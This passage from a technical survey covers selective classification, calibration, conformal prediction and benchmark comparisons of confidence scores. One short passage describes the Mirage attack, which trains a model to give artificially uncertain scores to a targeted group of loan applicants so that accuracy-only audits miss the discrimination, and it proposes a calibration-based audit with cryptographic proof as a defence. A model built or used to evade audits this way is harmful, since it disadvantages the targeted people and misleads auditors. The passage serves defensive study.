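They tested the effect of calibration using three networks on CIFAR-100, comparing ordinary training, temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and an ensemble of five models. The table gives excess AURC, then ECE, from the version in Rabanser's thesis.

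| Method | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but barely changed the excess AURC. The ensemble reduced the excess AURC by about a quarter, though part of that improvement may come from higher accuracy, since an ensemble also corrects some wrong answers. Switching from the small network to ResNet-18 made a much larger difference than switching between methods, so a better classifier helped more here than a better confidence score.

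Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether the confidence score missed information about errors, by training a small auxiliary network to predict from a ResNet-18's internal features whether its answer was wrong. On CIFAR-10, the auxiliary network improved little on the ResNet's own confidence as training went on. On CIFAR-100, it improved a lot, even on temperature-scaled confidence, so a wrong overall scale cannot fully explain the gap. On StanfordCars, a dataset of car models, only the ensemble left little room for improvement. Developers can use this check to detect a ranking problem before training an ensemble.

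The evidence on noise is less clear. Rabanser and Papernot found lower accuracy at each answer rate on CIFAR images whose labels people disagreed about. They also tested the language model Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice questions, where its excess AURC was 0.107 overall, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. But questions that divide people are often difficult as well as ambiguous, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of noise from that of capacity.

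Excess AURC rose sharply when the test data differed from the training data. CIFAR-10C contains CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise, fog and other damage at five levels of severity. Excess AURC rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.015 at level 1, 0.046 at level 3 and 0.106 at level 5. It also rose on Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset, when the test images came from a different hospital than the training images. Accuracy falls on damaged images, and lower accuracy can raise excess AURC by itself, so these figures do not measure how much the ranking deteriorated. However, abstention did remove a smaller share of the avoidable errors when accuracy was lower.

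### Unequal effects on groups

Selective risk can be low overall but high within a smaller group. In the two-hospital example from the calibration section, the first hospital had cases 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the second had the rest. A threshold that lets through cases 1 to 5 has a selective risk of 20%. At the first hospital, the classifier answers three of the five cases and gets all three right. At the second, it answers two and gets one wrong, so the selective risk there is 50%.

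In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed on five image and text datasets that abstention can widen existing differences in accuracy between groups, especially where a network has learned a misleading shortcut. For instance, a network that has mostly seen waterbirds photographed on water may rely on the background and be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land. Raising the confidence threshold can keep such mistakes while removing correct answers that were less confident, so accuracy fell in some groups.

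Their explanation uses a signed confidence score, positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. The classifier answers only when the score is far enough from zero. Suppose the scores in two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 in the first group and −0.25 in the second. Without abstention, accuracy is 84% in the first group and 40% in the second. If the classifier answers only when the score is above 1 or below −1, accuracy rises to 96% in the first group but falls to 32% in the second. It then answers 52% of cases in the first group and 33% in the second.

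This suggests correcting the classifier before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues trained networks to do well on the group with the highest loss, which brought the groups' accuracies closer together when the networks answered every input. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group. This kind of training requires the developer to know the relevant groups and label them in the training data.

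Calibration within the smaller group also matters. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined how a model called MedFuse predicted 25 clinical conditions. Where the model was poorly calibrated for patients who had the condition, usually the minority, abstaining improved its performance less or worsened it. This is a correlation across conditions, so it does not prove that better calibration would fix the problem, but developers can treat poor calibration in this group as a warning sign.

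Another remedy is a separate threshold and error limit for each group. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines whether a developer has enough calibration data to certify all these limits at once. The amount needed grows quickly with the number of groups. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% in all of 20 groups, a developer can allow a 0.25% chance of wrongly certifying each group. Each group then needs about 600 answered examples with no errors, or 12,000 in total. A small group may never supply 600, in which case the developer would have to accept a looser limit or refer all of its cases.

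A model's owner can also use abstention to disadvantage a group deliberately. Rabanser's thesis describes a lender that avoids openly rejecting certain applicants by making its model uncertain about them, which sends them into a slow manual review. An attack called Mirage does this by training the model to give nearly equal probabilities to all labels for the chosen group, with the correct label slightly higher. Accuracy stays high, so an audit that checks only accuracy misses the manipulation.

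The artificial uncertainty makes the model measurably miscalibrated, because it is right far more often than its confidence implies. The thesis proposes that an auditor measure calibration on a reference dataset and require a cryptographic proof from the lender that the scores come from the model in use. The lender can provide this proof without revealing the model. The audit can detect the attack only if the reference dataset includes enough people from the targeted group.

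## Conformal prediction: sets that contain the true label at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. A classifier that abstains, by contrast, gives no answer even when it has narrowed the possibilities to two labels. Conformal prediction works with any trained classifier and needs only calibration data and a little arithmetic. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the idea to work by Vovk, Gammerman and others in the late 1990s. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, dates from 2002.

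### The split method

The developer first chooses an error rate α, so that the sets should contain the true label in at least 1 − α of cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, begin with the simplest procedure:

1. Score each of the n calibration cases by 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The score is high when the classifier was badly wrong.
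2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. For a new case, compute the same score for every label, and include each label that scores no higher than the threshold.

For the ten cases and α = 0.2, k is 8.8 rounded up, which is 9. The ninth smallest score is 0.90, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.10.

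| Cases | Score of the true label | Prediction set | Contains the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.05 | first | yes |
| 5 | 0.96 | first | no |
| 6–8 | 0.25 | first, second | yes |
| 9 | 0.80 | first, second | yes |
| 10 | 0.90 | first, second, third | yes |

The sets have 1.6 labels on average and contain the true label in nine of the ten cases. The sets for cases 9 and 10, where the top label was wrong, include the right one. Case 5, the confident mistake, still gets a set containing only the wrong label, because the classifier gave it the same probabilities as cases 1 to 4, which also get single-label sets.

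A lower error rate would add the true label to the set for case 5, but it would also enlarge the set for every other case. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the tenth score, 0.96, so the sets include every label with a probability of at least 0.04. Cases 1 to 5 then get two labels each, and cases 6 to 10 get all three. With α = 0.05, k is 11, but there are only ten scores, so the method has to return every label for every case. In general, with n calibration cases, this happens whenever α is below 1/(n + 1).

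Temperature scaling with the temperature of 1.64 from the calibration section leaves all ten sets unchanged, although the lowest probability that enters a set rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. The ensemble of three networks changes the sets. It gives the true label of case 5 a probability of 0.36, which lowers that case's score to 0.64 and the ninth smallest score to 0.80, so a label now needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter a set. Case 5 gets two labels, including the right one, while case 10 gets a single wrong label. The average size drops slightly to 1.5, and the sets still contain the true label in nine of the ten cases.

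### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires only that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The developer trains the classifier on other data, so the n + 1 scores of the true labels are exchangeable too.

Suppose that no two scores are equal. The score of the new case's true label is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores. The set contains the true label exactly when that score is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score, which means that its rank is k or lower. Therefore

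P(the set contains the true label) = k / (n + 1)

Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With ten calibration cases and α = 0.2, it is 9/11, or 82%. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, it is 90.01%. If scores can be equal, as in the ten cases, the lower bound still holds but set coverage can exceed the upper bound. Angelopoulos and Bates note that breaking ties at random restores the upper bound, though practitioners usually skip this step.

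The calculation also shows why the method uses n + 1 instead of n. With ten cases and a target of 80% coverage, using n would set the threshold at the eighth smallest score, and a new score would fall at or below it with a probability of only 8/11, or 73%.

Conformal prediction can also be described as a statistical test of each label. A label's p-value is the share of the n + 1 scores (the n calibration scores and the label's own) that are at least as high as the label's own score. The set includes every label with a p-value above α. For example, a label with a probability of 0.10 has a score of 0.90. Two of the ten calibration scores are at least that high, so its p-value is 3/11, or 0.27, and the set includes it when α = 0.2. A label with a probability of 0.05 has a p-value of 2/11, or 0.18, so the set excludes it.

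The proof holds however good or bad the classifier is. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even if the scores were random noise, the sets would contain the true label at the chosen rate, because they would be random collections of labels large enough to do so. A better classifier or score makes the sets smaller and more informative.

### Set coverage for one calibration set

The guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. A developer usually has only one calibration set, and the threshold computed from it may give coverage of future cases somewhat above or below the target. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and they consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

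If the cases are independent and no scores are equal, coverage varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. At α = 0.1, its standard deviation is about 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases and 3 points with 100. With only ten calibration cases and α = 0.2, there is a 38% chance that coverage of future cases is below the 80% target and a 5% chance that it is below 60%.

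The developer can allow for this by choosing a higher threshold. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of future sets will contain the true label, the developer should use about the 916th smallest of 1,000 scores instead of the 901st. This guarantee resembles Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee for selective risk. It requires independent cases, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that a large calibration set resembles future data.

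### Retraining for every candidate label

Split conformal prediction reserves some labelled data for calibration, which leaves less for training. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both purposes. For each possible label of a new case, it adds the case to the training data with that label, retrains the classifier and scores every example. It includes the label in the prediction set if the new case's score is not unusually high compared with the others.

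Full conformal prediction trains on the new case, with each candidate label in turn, along with the n training examples. If the classifier were trained only on the n examples, it would have fitted them but not the new case, so their scores would be too low for a fair comparison. When the candidate is the true label, the new case is one of n + 1 exchangeable training examples, and the same proof applies, provided that the training method treats all examples alike. The guarantee does not depend on the results for the wrong labels.

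Full conformal prediction requires so much computation that a classifier with 1,000 labels would need 1,000 rounds of training for a single new photograph. The jackknife+ falls between full and split conformal prediction, training one model for each example left out. Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation*, report that it guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% for α = 0.1.

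Full conformal prediction also lacks the assurance about individual datasets that the beta distribution gives for the split method. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which roughly a share α of training sets produce prediction sets that miss the true label in every future case. The average guarantee still holds because coverage on the other training sets is high enough to offset these failures. Scores used in practice may well avoid this problem, but no general theorem rules it out.

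In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) compared full and split conformal prediction on CIFAR-10 and on CoraML, a dataset of connected items. To reduce the computation the full method needs, they fine-tuned a trained model for each candidate label instead of training from scratch. With few calibration cases and many input features, full conformal sets were larger than split ones, contrary to the usual argument that the full method produces smaller sets when labelled data are scarce. The full sets became smaller than the split sets only as the data grew or the number of features fell.

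Two opposing effects explain this. Training on the calibration data improves the model, which shrinks the sets. But training on the new case with a wrong label shifts the model's predictions towards that label, and if there are few similar examples to counteract the shift, the wrong label enters the set. Scarce data therefore strengthens the case for using every example, but also worsens the method's main weakness.

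### LAC, APS and RAPS

The score in the ten-case example is called LAC, for least ambiguous classifier. It gives the smallest sets on average if the classifier's probabilities are correct. Each label added to a set raises coverage in proportion to that label's probability, so choosing the most probable labels across all cases reaches a given coverage with the fewest labels.

LAC keeps its sets small partly by including too few labels in hard cases. If twelve labels are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.083, so a cut-off of 0.10 excludes them all and leaves the set empty. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that LAC's sets tend to contain the true label too rarely for hard groups and more often than necessary for easy ones.

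Adaptive prediction sets (APS) address this with a different score. A label's APS score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the labels ranked above it. If the probabilities were exact, a threshold of 0.9 would mean adding labels until their combined probability reached 90%, so the set in the twelve-label case would include most of those labels. A real network's probabilities are not exact, so APS takes the threshold from the calibration data as before.

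For the ten cases, the APS scores are 0.95 for cases 1 to 4, 0.99 for case 5, 0.75 for cases 6 to 8, 0.95 for case 9 and 1.00 for case 10. The ninth smallest score is 0.99, and every case gets a set of the first two labels. These sets include the true label for the confident mistake but not for case 10, and the average size increases from 1.6 to 2. Because all the sets are the same size, their size doesn't show which cases are harder.

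With many labels, APS can produce very large sets. Suppose a classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.80 and divides the rest equally among 999 others. With a threshold of 0.90, the set contains 500 labels, almost all of them implausible. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty to a label's score for each place it falls below a chosen rank. With a penalty of 0.01 for each place below the fifth and the same threshold, the set would have 14 labels. In practice, calibrating on the penalised scores would also shift the threshold.

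*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) tested both scores on nine ImageNet classifiers after temperature scaling. Both came very close to the target coverage, but RAPS sets were much smaller on average. RAPS sets were larger for difficult images than for easy ones, though a larger penalty reduced this difference. Choosing the penalty therefore means trading off small sets against sets whose size reflects difficulty.

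### When softmax scores hide the difficulty

LAC, APS and RAPS all start from softmax probabilities, so a confident mistake distorts the results of all three. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) gives the example of a network that was almost equally confident about two CIFAR-100 images (1.0 and 0.998) but ranked the true label first for one and 27th for the other.

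They add information from the logits that softmax discards. Adding ten to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds ten to the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials, which is the negative of the free energy. For example, this logarithm is 3 for logits of 2.71, 1.39 and 0, and 13 after the addition. For the two CIFAR-100 images, it was 32.5 and 14.1.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues multiply each score by a factor that grows with this value. Large logits push the scores of wrong labels over the threshold, which shrinks the set, while small logits let more labels in. The coverage guarantee still holds because the scaled score is just another score. The table shows average set sizes on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

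| Target coverage | APS | APS with energy | RAPS | RAPS with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 95% | 3.99 | 3.84 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| 97.5% | 11.72 | 10.11 | 10.56 | 9.18 |
| 99% | 39.08 | 32.93 | 37.01 | 31.47 |

Energy made little difference at 90% coverage but reduced the size of the sets by about 15% at 99%. It helped more when some classes were much rarer than others in the training data. On a moderately unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, the average APS set at 95% coverage shrank from 17.2 labels to 13.3.

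The difference between APS and RAPS is also much smaller in the table than in the 2020 experiments, and APS had the smaller sets at 90% and 95%. The two studies used different networks and settings, so developers should compare the scores on their own classifier.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues argue that energy measures epistemic uncertainty because it corresponds to how common an input is according to the model. Ordinary training only weakly supports this interpretation, because adding the same amount to all of an image's logits leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. The loss therefore does not require larger logits for familiar images, but the measured improvements show that networks often produce them anyway.

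### Average coverage and coverage for one person

As the first section noted, set coverage is an average over all cases, which is called marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it can be 90% even if the sets never contain the true label in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which requires

P(the set contains the true label | input = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

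No useful method can guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α at every input, for every distribution, when inputs vary continuously. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) credits this result to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. A method with such a guarantee must include every label, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α at every input. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 labels, its sets would contain at least 900 labels on average. A method that ignores the data could give the same guarantee, also averaging 900 labels, by randomly returning all the labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

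The proof takes any input x and any label y, and alters the distribution so that a tiny share ε of cases are exact copies of x with the label y, while the rest follow the original distribution. The method must work for this altered distribution too, where x always has the label y, so it must include y at x with a probability of at least 1 − α. A sample of n examples contains one of the copies with a probability of at most nε, so under the original distribution the method must still include y at x with a probability of at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this probability must be at least 1 − α.

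A method that guarantees conditional coverage everywhere has to return uninformative sets even on easy data. A method can still come close to conditional coverage on a particular problem, but the developer cannot be sure that it does without further assumptions.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, looked for weaker goals that might be achievable. One is coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, even if the groups aren't named in advance. Ordinary conformal prediction can meet this goal with an error rate of αδ, which is 1% when α and δ are both 0.1. Even if all the errors fell within one tenth of the population, 90% of the sets in that tenth would still contain the true label.

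This makes the prediction sets much larger. In the ImageNet results above, raising coverage from 90% to 99% increased the average APS set from 1.6 labels to 39. For numerical predictions, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because any method's intervals must on average be about as long as those an ideal method with full knowledge of the distribution would need at the stricter level.

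### Separate thresholds for groups and classes

Coverage within groups is much easier to guarantee if the developer chooses the groups in advance and they do not overlap. The developer then computes a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration cases, and the original proof applies within each group.

In the two-hospital example from the calibration section, the first hospital had cases 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. With five cases per hospital and α = 0.2, each hospital's threshold is its fifth smallest score. The threshold is 0.25 at the first hospital, so every patient there gets a single label. It is 0.96 at the second, so cases 4 and 5 get two labels and cases 8, 9 and 10 get all three. Every set contains the true label. The first hospital no longer needs larger sets to make up for the errors at the second.

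Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe coverage within each class, so that the sets contain a rare disease as reliably as a common one. The true class of a new case is unknown, so the method compares the score of each candidate label only with the scores of calibration cases that have that label. For instance, it includes "melanoma" in the set if that label's score is no higher than the threshold calculated from known melanomas. Grouping by input features and grouping by class are both forms of Mondrian conformal prediction, which allows any division of the cases into groups based on the input, the label or both.

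This approach works poorly for small classes. At α = 0.1, a class with fewer than nine calibration cases has no usable threshold, so its label enters every set. At α = 0.2, the minimum is four cases. Only two of the ten cases have the second label and one has the third, so class-wise sets would always contain both of those labels.

Other methods aim for approximate conditional coverage by making further assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* mentions one from 2024 that assumes the scores follow a mixture of several distributions. That method's guarantee depends on this assumption, which ordinary conformal prediction does not need.

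### Limiting other kinds of loss

Set coverage treats every missing label as equally serious. Conformal risk control limits the average of another loss, such as the share of a tumour that an outline on a scan leaves out. The loss must have a known maximum B, and it must never increase when the set or outline grows. The method uses the smallest threshold λ for which

(loss₁(λ) + … + loss_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

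The B in the numerator allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. That case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss is at most α. If the loss is 1 when the set omits the true label and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction.

Suppose that in the ten cases the second label is a serious illness, with a loss of 1 if the set leaves it out when it is the true label, and the third is a minor complaint, with a loss of 0.1. The limit on the average loss is 0.2. At a threshold of 0.80, the sets miss the true label in cases 5 and 10, for a total loss of 1.1. Adding 1 and dividing by 11 gives 0.19, which is within the limit. Lowering the threshold to the next score, 0.25, would also miss the true label in case 9 and give 0.28. At 0.80, the sets include only labels with a probability of at least 0.20, so the average set has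 1.4 labels instead of 1.6. The reduction comes from case 10, where the missing label is the minor complaint.

Selective risk does not meet the requirement that larger sets never increase the loss, so it needed the separate extension described in the previous section.

### What set size measures

Users often take a large set as a sign of uncertainty and a small one as a sign of confidence. Angelopoulos and Bates encourage this reading but recommend checking it, because the coverage guarantee does not ensure that hard cases get larger sets. One of their checks is to measure coverage separately for each set size. In the ten-case example, the single-label sets from LAC contain the true label in four of five cases, and the larger sets contain it in all five. Anyone who treats single-label sets as safe answers needs to know the coverage of those sets as well as the overall rate.

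Set size also depends on choices unrelated to the individual case. The set for case 1 grows from one label to two if α changes from 0.2 to 0.1, or if the developer switches from LAC to APS. A smaller set can mean less confidence. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, returning only its top label for every case would exceed a 90% coverage target, so LAC returns some empty sets to bring coverage down to the target. The empty sets go to the cases with the lowest top probability, where the classifier is least confident.

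Prediction sets may barely grow on unfamiliar inputs. Akhavan Attar and colleagues took a network calibrated on CIFAR-100 and showed it photographs of places, which none of its hundred labels fit. With a 90% target, RAPS sets averaged 3.7 labels on these photographs, compared with 3.1 on ordinary test images. APS sets grew from 3.2 labels to 6.2, and averaged 87 on the photographs when the score included energy. The coverage guarantee does not apply to such images, so a small set gives false reassurance.

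Like a single softmax output, a conformal set does not show whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic, even on familiar data. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the difference between full and split conformal sets is connected to epistemic uncertainty. They define a model's formability as how much a label's probability increases after the model trains on the new case with that label.

Suppose two equally plausible models give the label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. After training on the case with that label, Bayes' rule weights the models 0.9 and 0.1, and the average rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The formability is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. Multiplying it by the original average of 0.5 gives 0.16, which is the variance between the two models. If both models had given 0.5, the extra example would not have changed the average, and the formability and the variance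 would both be zero.

The same relation holds for any Bayesian model. If p is the probability that each plausible model gives the label, and E is the average over those models, the average after training on that label is E[p²] / E[p]. Subtracting E[p] gives the formability, and multiplying the formability by E[p] gives the variance of p, E[p²] − E[p]². Formability therefore measures the same disagreement that ensembles and dropout are used to estimate. It contributes to the difference in size between full and split sets, and it shrinks as calibration data grow.

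The difference in set size is a poor measure of uncertainty because it reflects only whether each label is in or out, not how far its probability moved. Zargarbashi and colleagues got better results by using formability directly. In many of their tests on images and graphs, formability detected errors about as well as the best existing methods. However, it requires refitting the model for every candidate label, and the exact relation holds only for Bayesian training. The analysis also covers only the LAC score, so the link between set size and epistemic uncertainty remains an open question for APS and RAPS.

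## Measured comparisons: which score finds errors, and when a set beats an abstention

Any confidence score can rank a classifier's answers, so every score can be tested the same way, by refusing the most doubtful cases first and measuring accuracy on the rest. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 23 methods in *probly*, using the software package of the same name. Shared code and training settings make differences between the methods easier to interpret.

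### A common benchmark

Their main network was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet photographs. They started from published weights, trained for 20 more passes over the data and repeated each experiment three times. The ensemble had ten networks, and dropout used 100 forward passes at a dropout rate of 0.5. For most methods, they ranked cases by the entropy of the averaged prediction.

The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy among the answered images against the share refused. The area under it is the average accuracy over all answer rates, which equals 1 minus the AURC. Hofman and colleagues also tested whether the methods detect images that belong to none of the network's classes. In this test, the AUROC is the probability that such an image gets a higher uncertainty than an ordinary test image. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses one network and measures how far an image's internal features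 lie from those of the training images.

| Method | Average accuracy, ImageNet | AUROC, unfamiliar but similar images | AUROC, very unfamiliar images | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 |
| Vector scaling | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.993 |
| Label smoothing | 0.905 | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.979 |
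| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.990 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 |

A single ordinary network was hard to improve on at detecting its own errors. On ImageNet, the ensemble lowered the average error rate among answered images from 7.3% to 6.5%, and some of that gain may come from better predictions rather than better ranking of images by confidence. The ensemble took about 25 hours to train, compared with three for the single network.

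The ensemble helped more on CIFAR-10, where the average error rate fell from 0.7% to 0.3%. Its members there started from different random weights, whereas the ImageNet members all started from the same published weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. The shared start may have limited their disagreement, so the ImageNet result may understate what ten fully separate networks can do. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that the shared start mattered.

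Dropout did slightly worse than the single network at ranking errors on both datasets, despite needing 100 passes per image. Vector scaling did much worse on ImageNet, which supports Rabanser and Papernot's advice against using it for abstention.

The ensemble had a clear advantage on very unfamiliar images, such as close-up textures, but almost none on images that resembled the training classes. Hofman and colleagues recommend ensembles for users who need good results across several tasks, and DDU for those who can train only one network. There is reason for caution about DDU, however, because its AUROC on the images that resembled the training classes was 0.681.

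A third task was active learning, in which a developer starts with few labels and repeatedly chooses which examples to label next. On a synthetic tabular dataset, a dropout network averaged 0.655 accuracy over the rounds with examples chosen by epistemic uncertainty, which in theory should be the best guide. It averaged 0.822 with examples chosen by total uncertainty, and an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples averaged 0.875.

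On CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 0.843 with either kind of uncertainty. An ordinary network reached 0.815 by choosing images where its top two probabilities were closest. But an ensemble that chose at random matched that network, so much of the ensemble's advantage came from being a better classifier. Hofman and colleagues note that epistemic uncertainty may be the right guide in principle, if methods could estimate it better.

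### What earlier large studies found

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) had already reported a similarly strong result for the single network in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, which compared methods from several research fields that had each used their own tests. None of the methods from the literature beat the top softmax probability across all the datasets and kinds of unfamiliar data tested. They counted the average top probability over 50 dropout passes as a version of this baseline, and they did not test deep ensembles.

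The table gives some of their results for a convolutional network on ordinary test images. The figures are AURC in percent, so lower is better. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. Deep Gamblers is the betting method from the section on selective classification.

| Score | Wildlife cameras | Tissue images | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
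|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, one pass | 6.23 | 1.01 | 7.02 | 0.56 |
| Top probability, dropout average | 5.26 | 0.69 | 6.70 | 0.52 |
| Mutual information between dropout passes | 5.35 | 0.74 | 7.69 | 0.57 |
| ConfidNet | 14.30 | 0.50 | 7.27 | 0.53 |
| Deep Gamblers reserve | 10.10 | 0.41 | 8.98 | 0.54 |

The specialised scores did best on tissue images but did much worse than other scores on photographs from wildlife cameras. A developer who had seen only the tissue results would have chosen the wrong method for the wildlife photographs.

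The ranking of ConfidNet and dropout also depends on the metric. On both CIFAR datasets, ConfidNet separated right from wrong answers better than the dropout average did, as measured by AUROC. Dropout did better on AURC, which reflects both this separation and the classifier's accuracy. Dropout made the classifier more accurate, so there were fewer errors to find.

Jaeger and colleagues found that mutual information had no advantage on images from new classes, where it should have had one because the network lacks knowledge. They concluded that their experiments could not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. This agrees with the active learning results above.

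*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, including both images and tables. Earlier studies had used at most ten datasets. Most methods showed no statistically significant difference, and the best choice depended on the user's goal, such as a low error rate or a reliable answer rate.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested 523 published ImageNet classifiers, mostly using the plain top probability as the confidence score. One Vision Transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images where it was most confident. A large EfficientNet could not reach 95% accuracy however few images it answered, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong.

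The EfficientNet had better overall accuracy and a better AURC than a smaller Vision Transformer, but the Transformer stayed above 95% accuracy at every answer rate below 50%. Someone who needed 95% accuracy would have picked the wrong network by comparing either overall accuracy or AURC. Among training methods, distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, improved both AUROC and ECE the most. It often worked even when the imitated network was worse on both measures.

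Calibration and ranking improved together in some families of networks but not in others. Networks with a better AUROC tended to have a lower ECE among 33 ResNets, but a higher ECE among 28 XCiT networks.

Galil and colleagues also found that dropout consistently worsened the ranking, whereas Jaeger and colleagues found that it improved the AURC of the convolutional networks they tested. Galil and colleagues ranked cases by entropy over 30 passes, while Jaeger and colleagues averaged the top probability and used the AURC, which also improves with accuracy. The benefit also depended on the network within the study by Jaeger and colleagues. For a Vision Transformer on the wildlife photographs, the dropout average worsened the AURC from 8.6% to 11.3%.

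### Why studies disagree about temperature scaling

Temperature scaling improved the ranking for most of the 523 classifiers, but it lowered average accuracy on ImageNet in the *probly* benchmark. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studies networks that label every pixel of an image, found no effect, with an AUROC for finding wrong pixels of 0.722 before and after scaling. Rabanser and Papernot say the effect on selection depends on context.

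With only two labels, temperature scaling cannot change how cases rank by top probability. That probability equals 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)), where the gap is the difference between the two logits and T is the temperature. A case with a larger gap has a higher top probability at any temperature.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change the order of the cases. In the ten-case example, case 10 was tied with cases 6 to 9, and the fitted temperature puts it slightly below them. Since case 10 is an error, the AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.69. A temperature of 0.5 would put case 10 above cases 6 to 9 and lower the AUROC to 0.55.

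This happens because temperature changes how much the weaker labels count. At very low temperatures, the order of predictions depends only on the gap between the two highest logits. At very high temperatures, it depends on the gap between the highest logit and the average of all of them. Scaling therefore helps or harms depending on whether a network's errors tend to have one strong rival label or several weaker ones. Galil and colleagues found that networks with a fitted temperature below 1 tended to gain in AUROC and those with a temperature above 1 tended to lose, but the ten cases go the other way.

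The choice of score adds to the disagreement. Galil and colleagues ranked cases by top probability, while Hofman and colleagues mostly used entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all the labels. In the ten cases, entropy is 0.99 bits for cases 6 to 9 and 1.05 bits for case 10, so it ranks case 10 as less certain than cases 6 to 9 without scaling.

Hofman and colleagues measured how much the choice of score matters for methods that produce several predictions. For an ensemble of last-layer heads on ImageNet, the AURC was 9.8% with entropy and 7.5% with the top probability. For dropout, entropy was better, at 8.0% compared with 8.5%. Temperature scaling had worsened the AURC by 1.3 percentage points, so a different score could plausibly have changed that result, though they did not test this.

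The choice of metric can also reverse a result, because AURC and AUROC weight errors differently. Scaling is meant to improve ECE but can worsen it, because the fit minimises log loss instead. In the segmentation study, scaling raised a dropout network's ECE from 0.035 to 0.043. The network was already well calibrated, so there was little to gain.

Some of the benefit comes purely from avoiding rounding. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which is too coarse to distinguish values extremely close to 1. With two labels, logit gaps of 20 and 30 both give a stored probability of exactly 1, so the two cases tie. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are about 0.99995 and 0.9999997, so the two cases can be ranked again.

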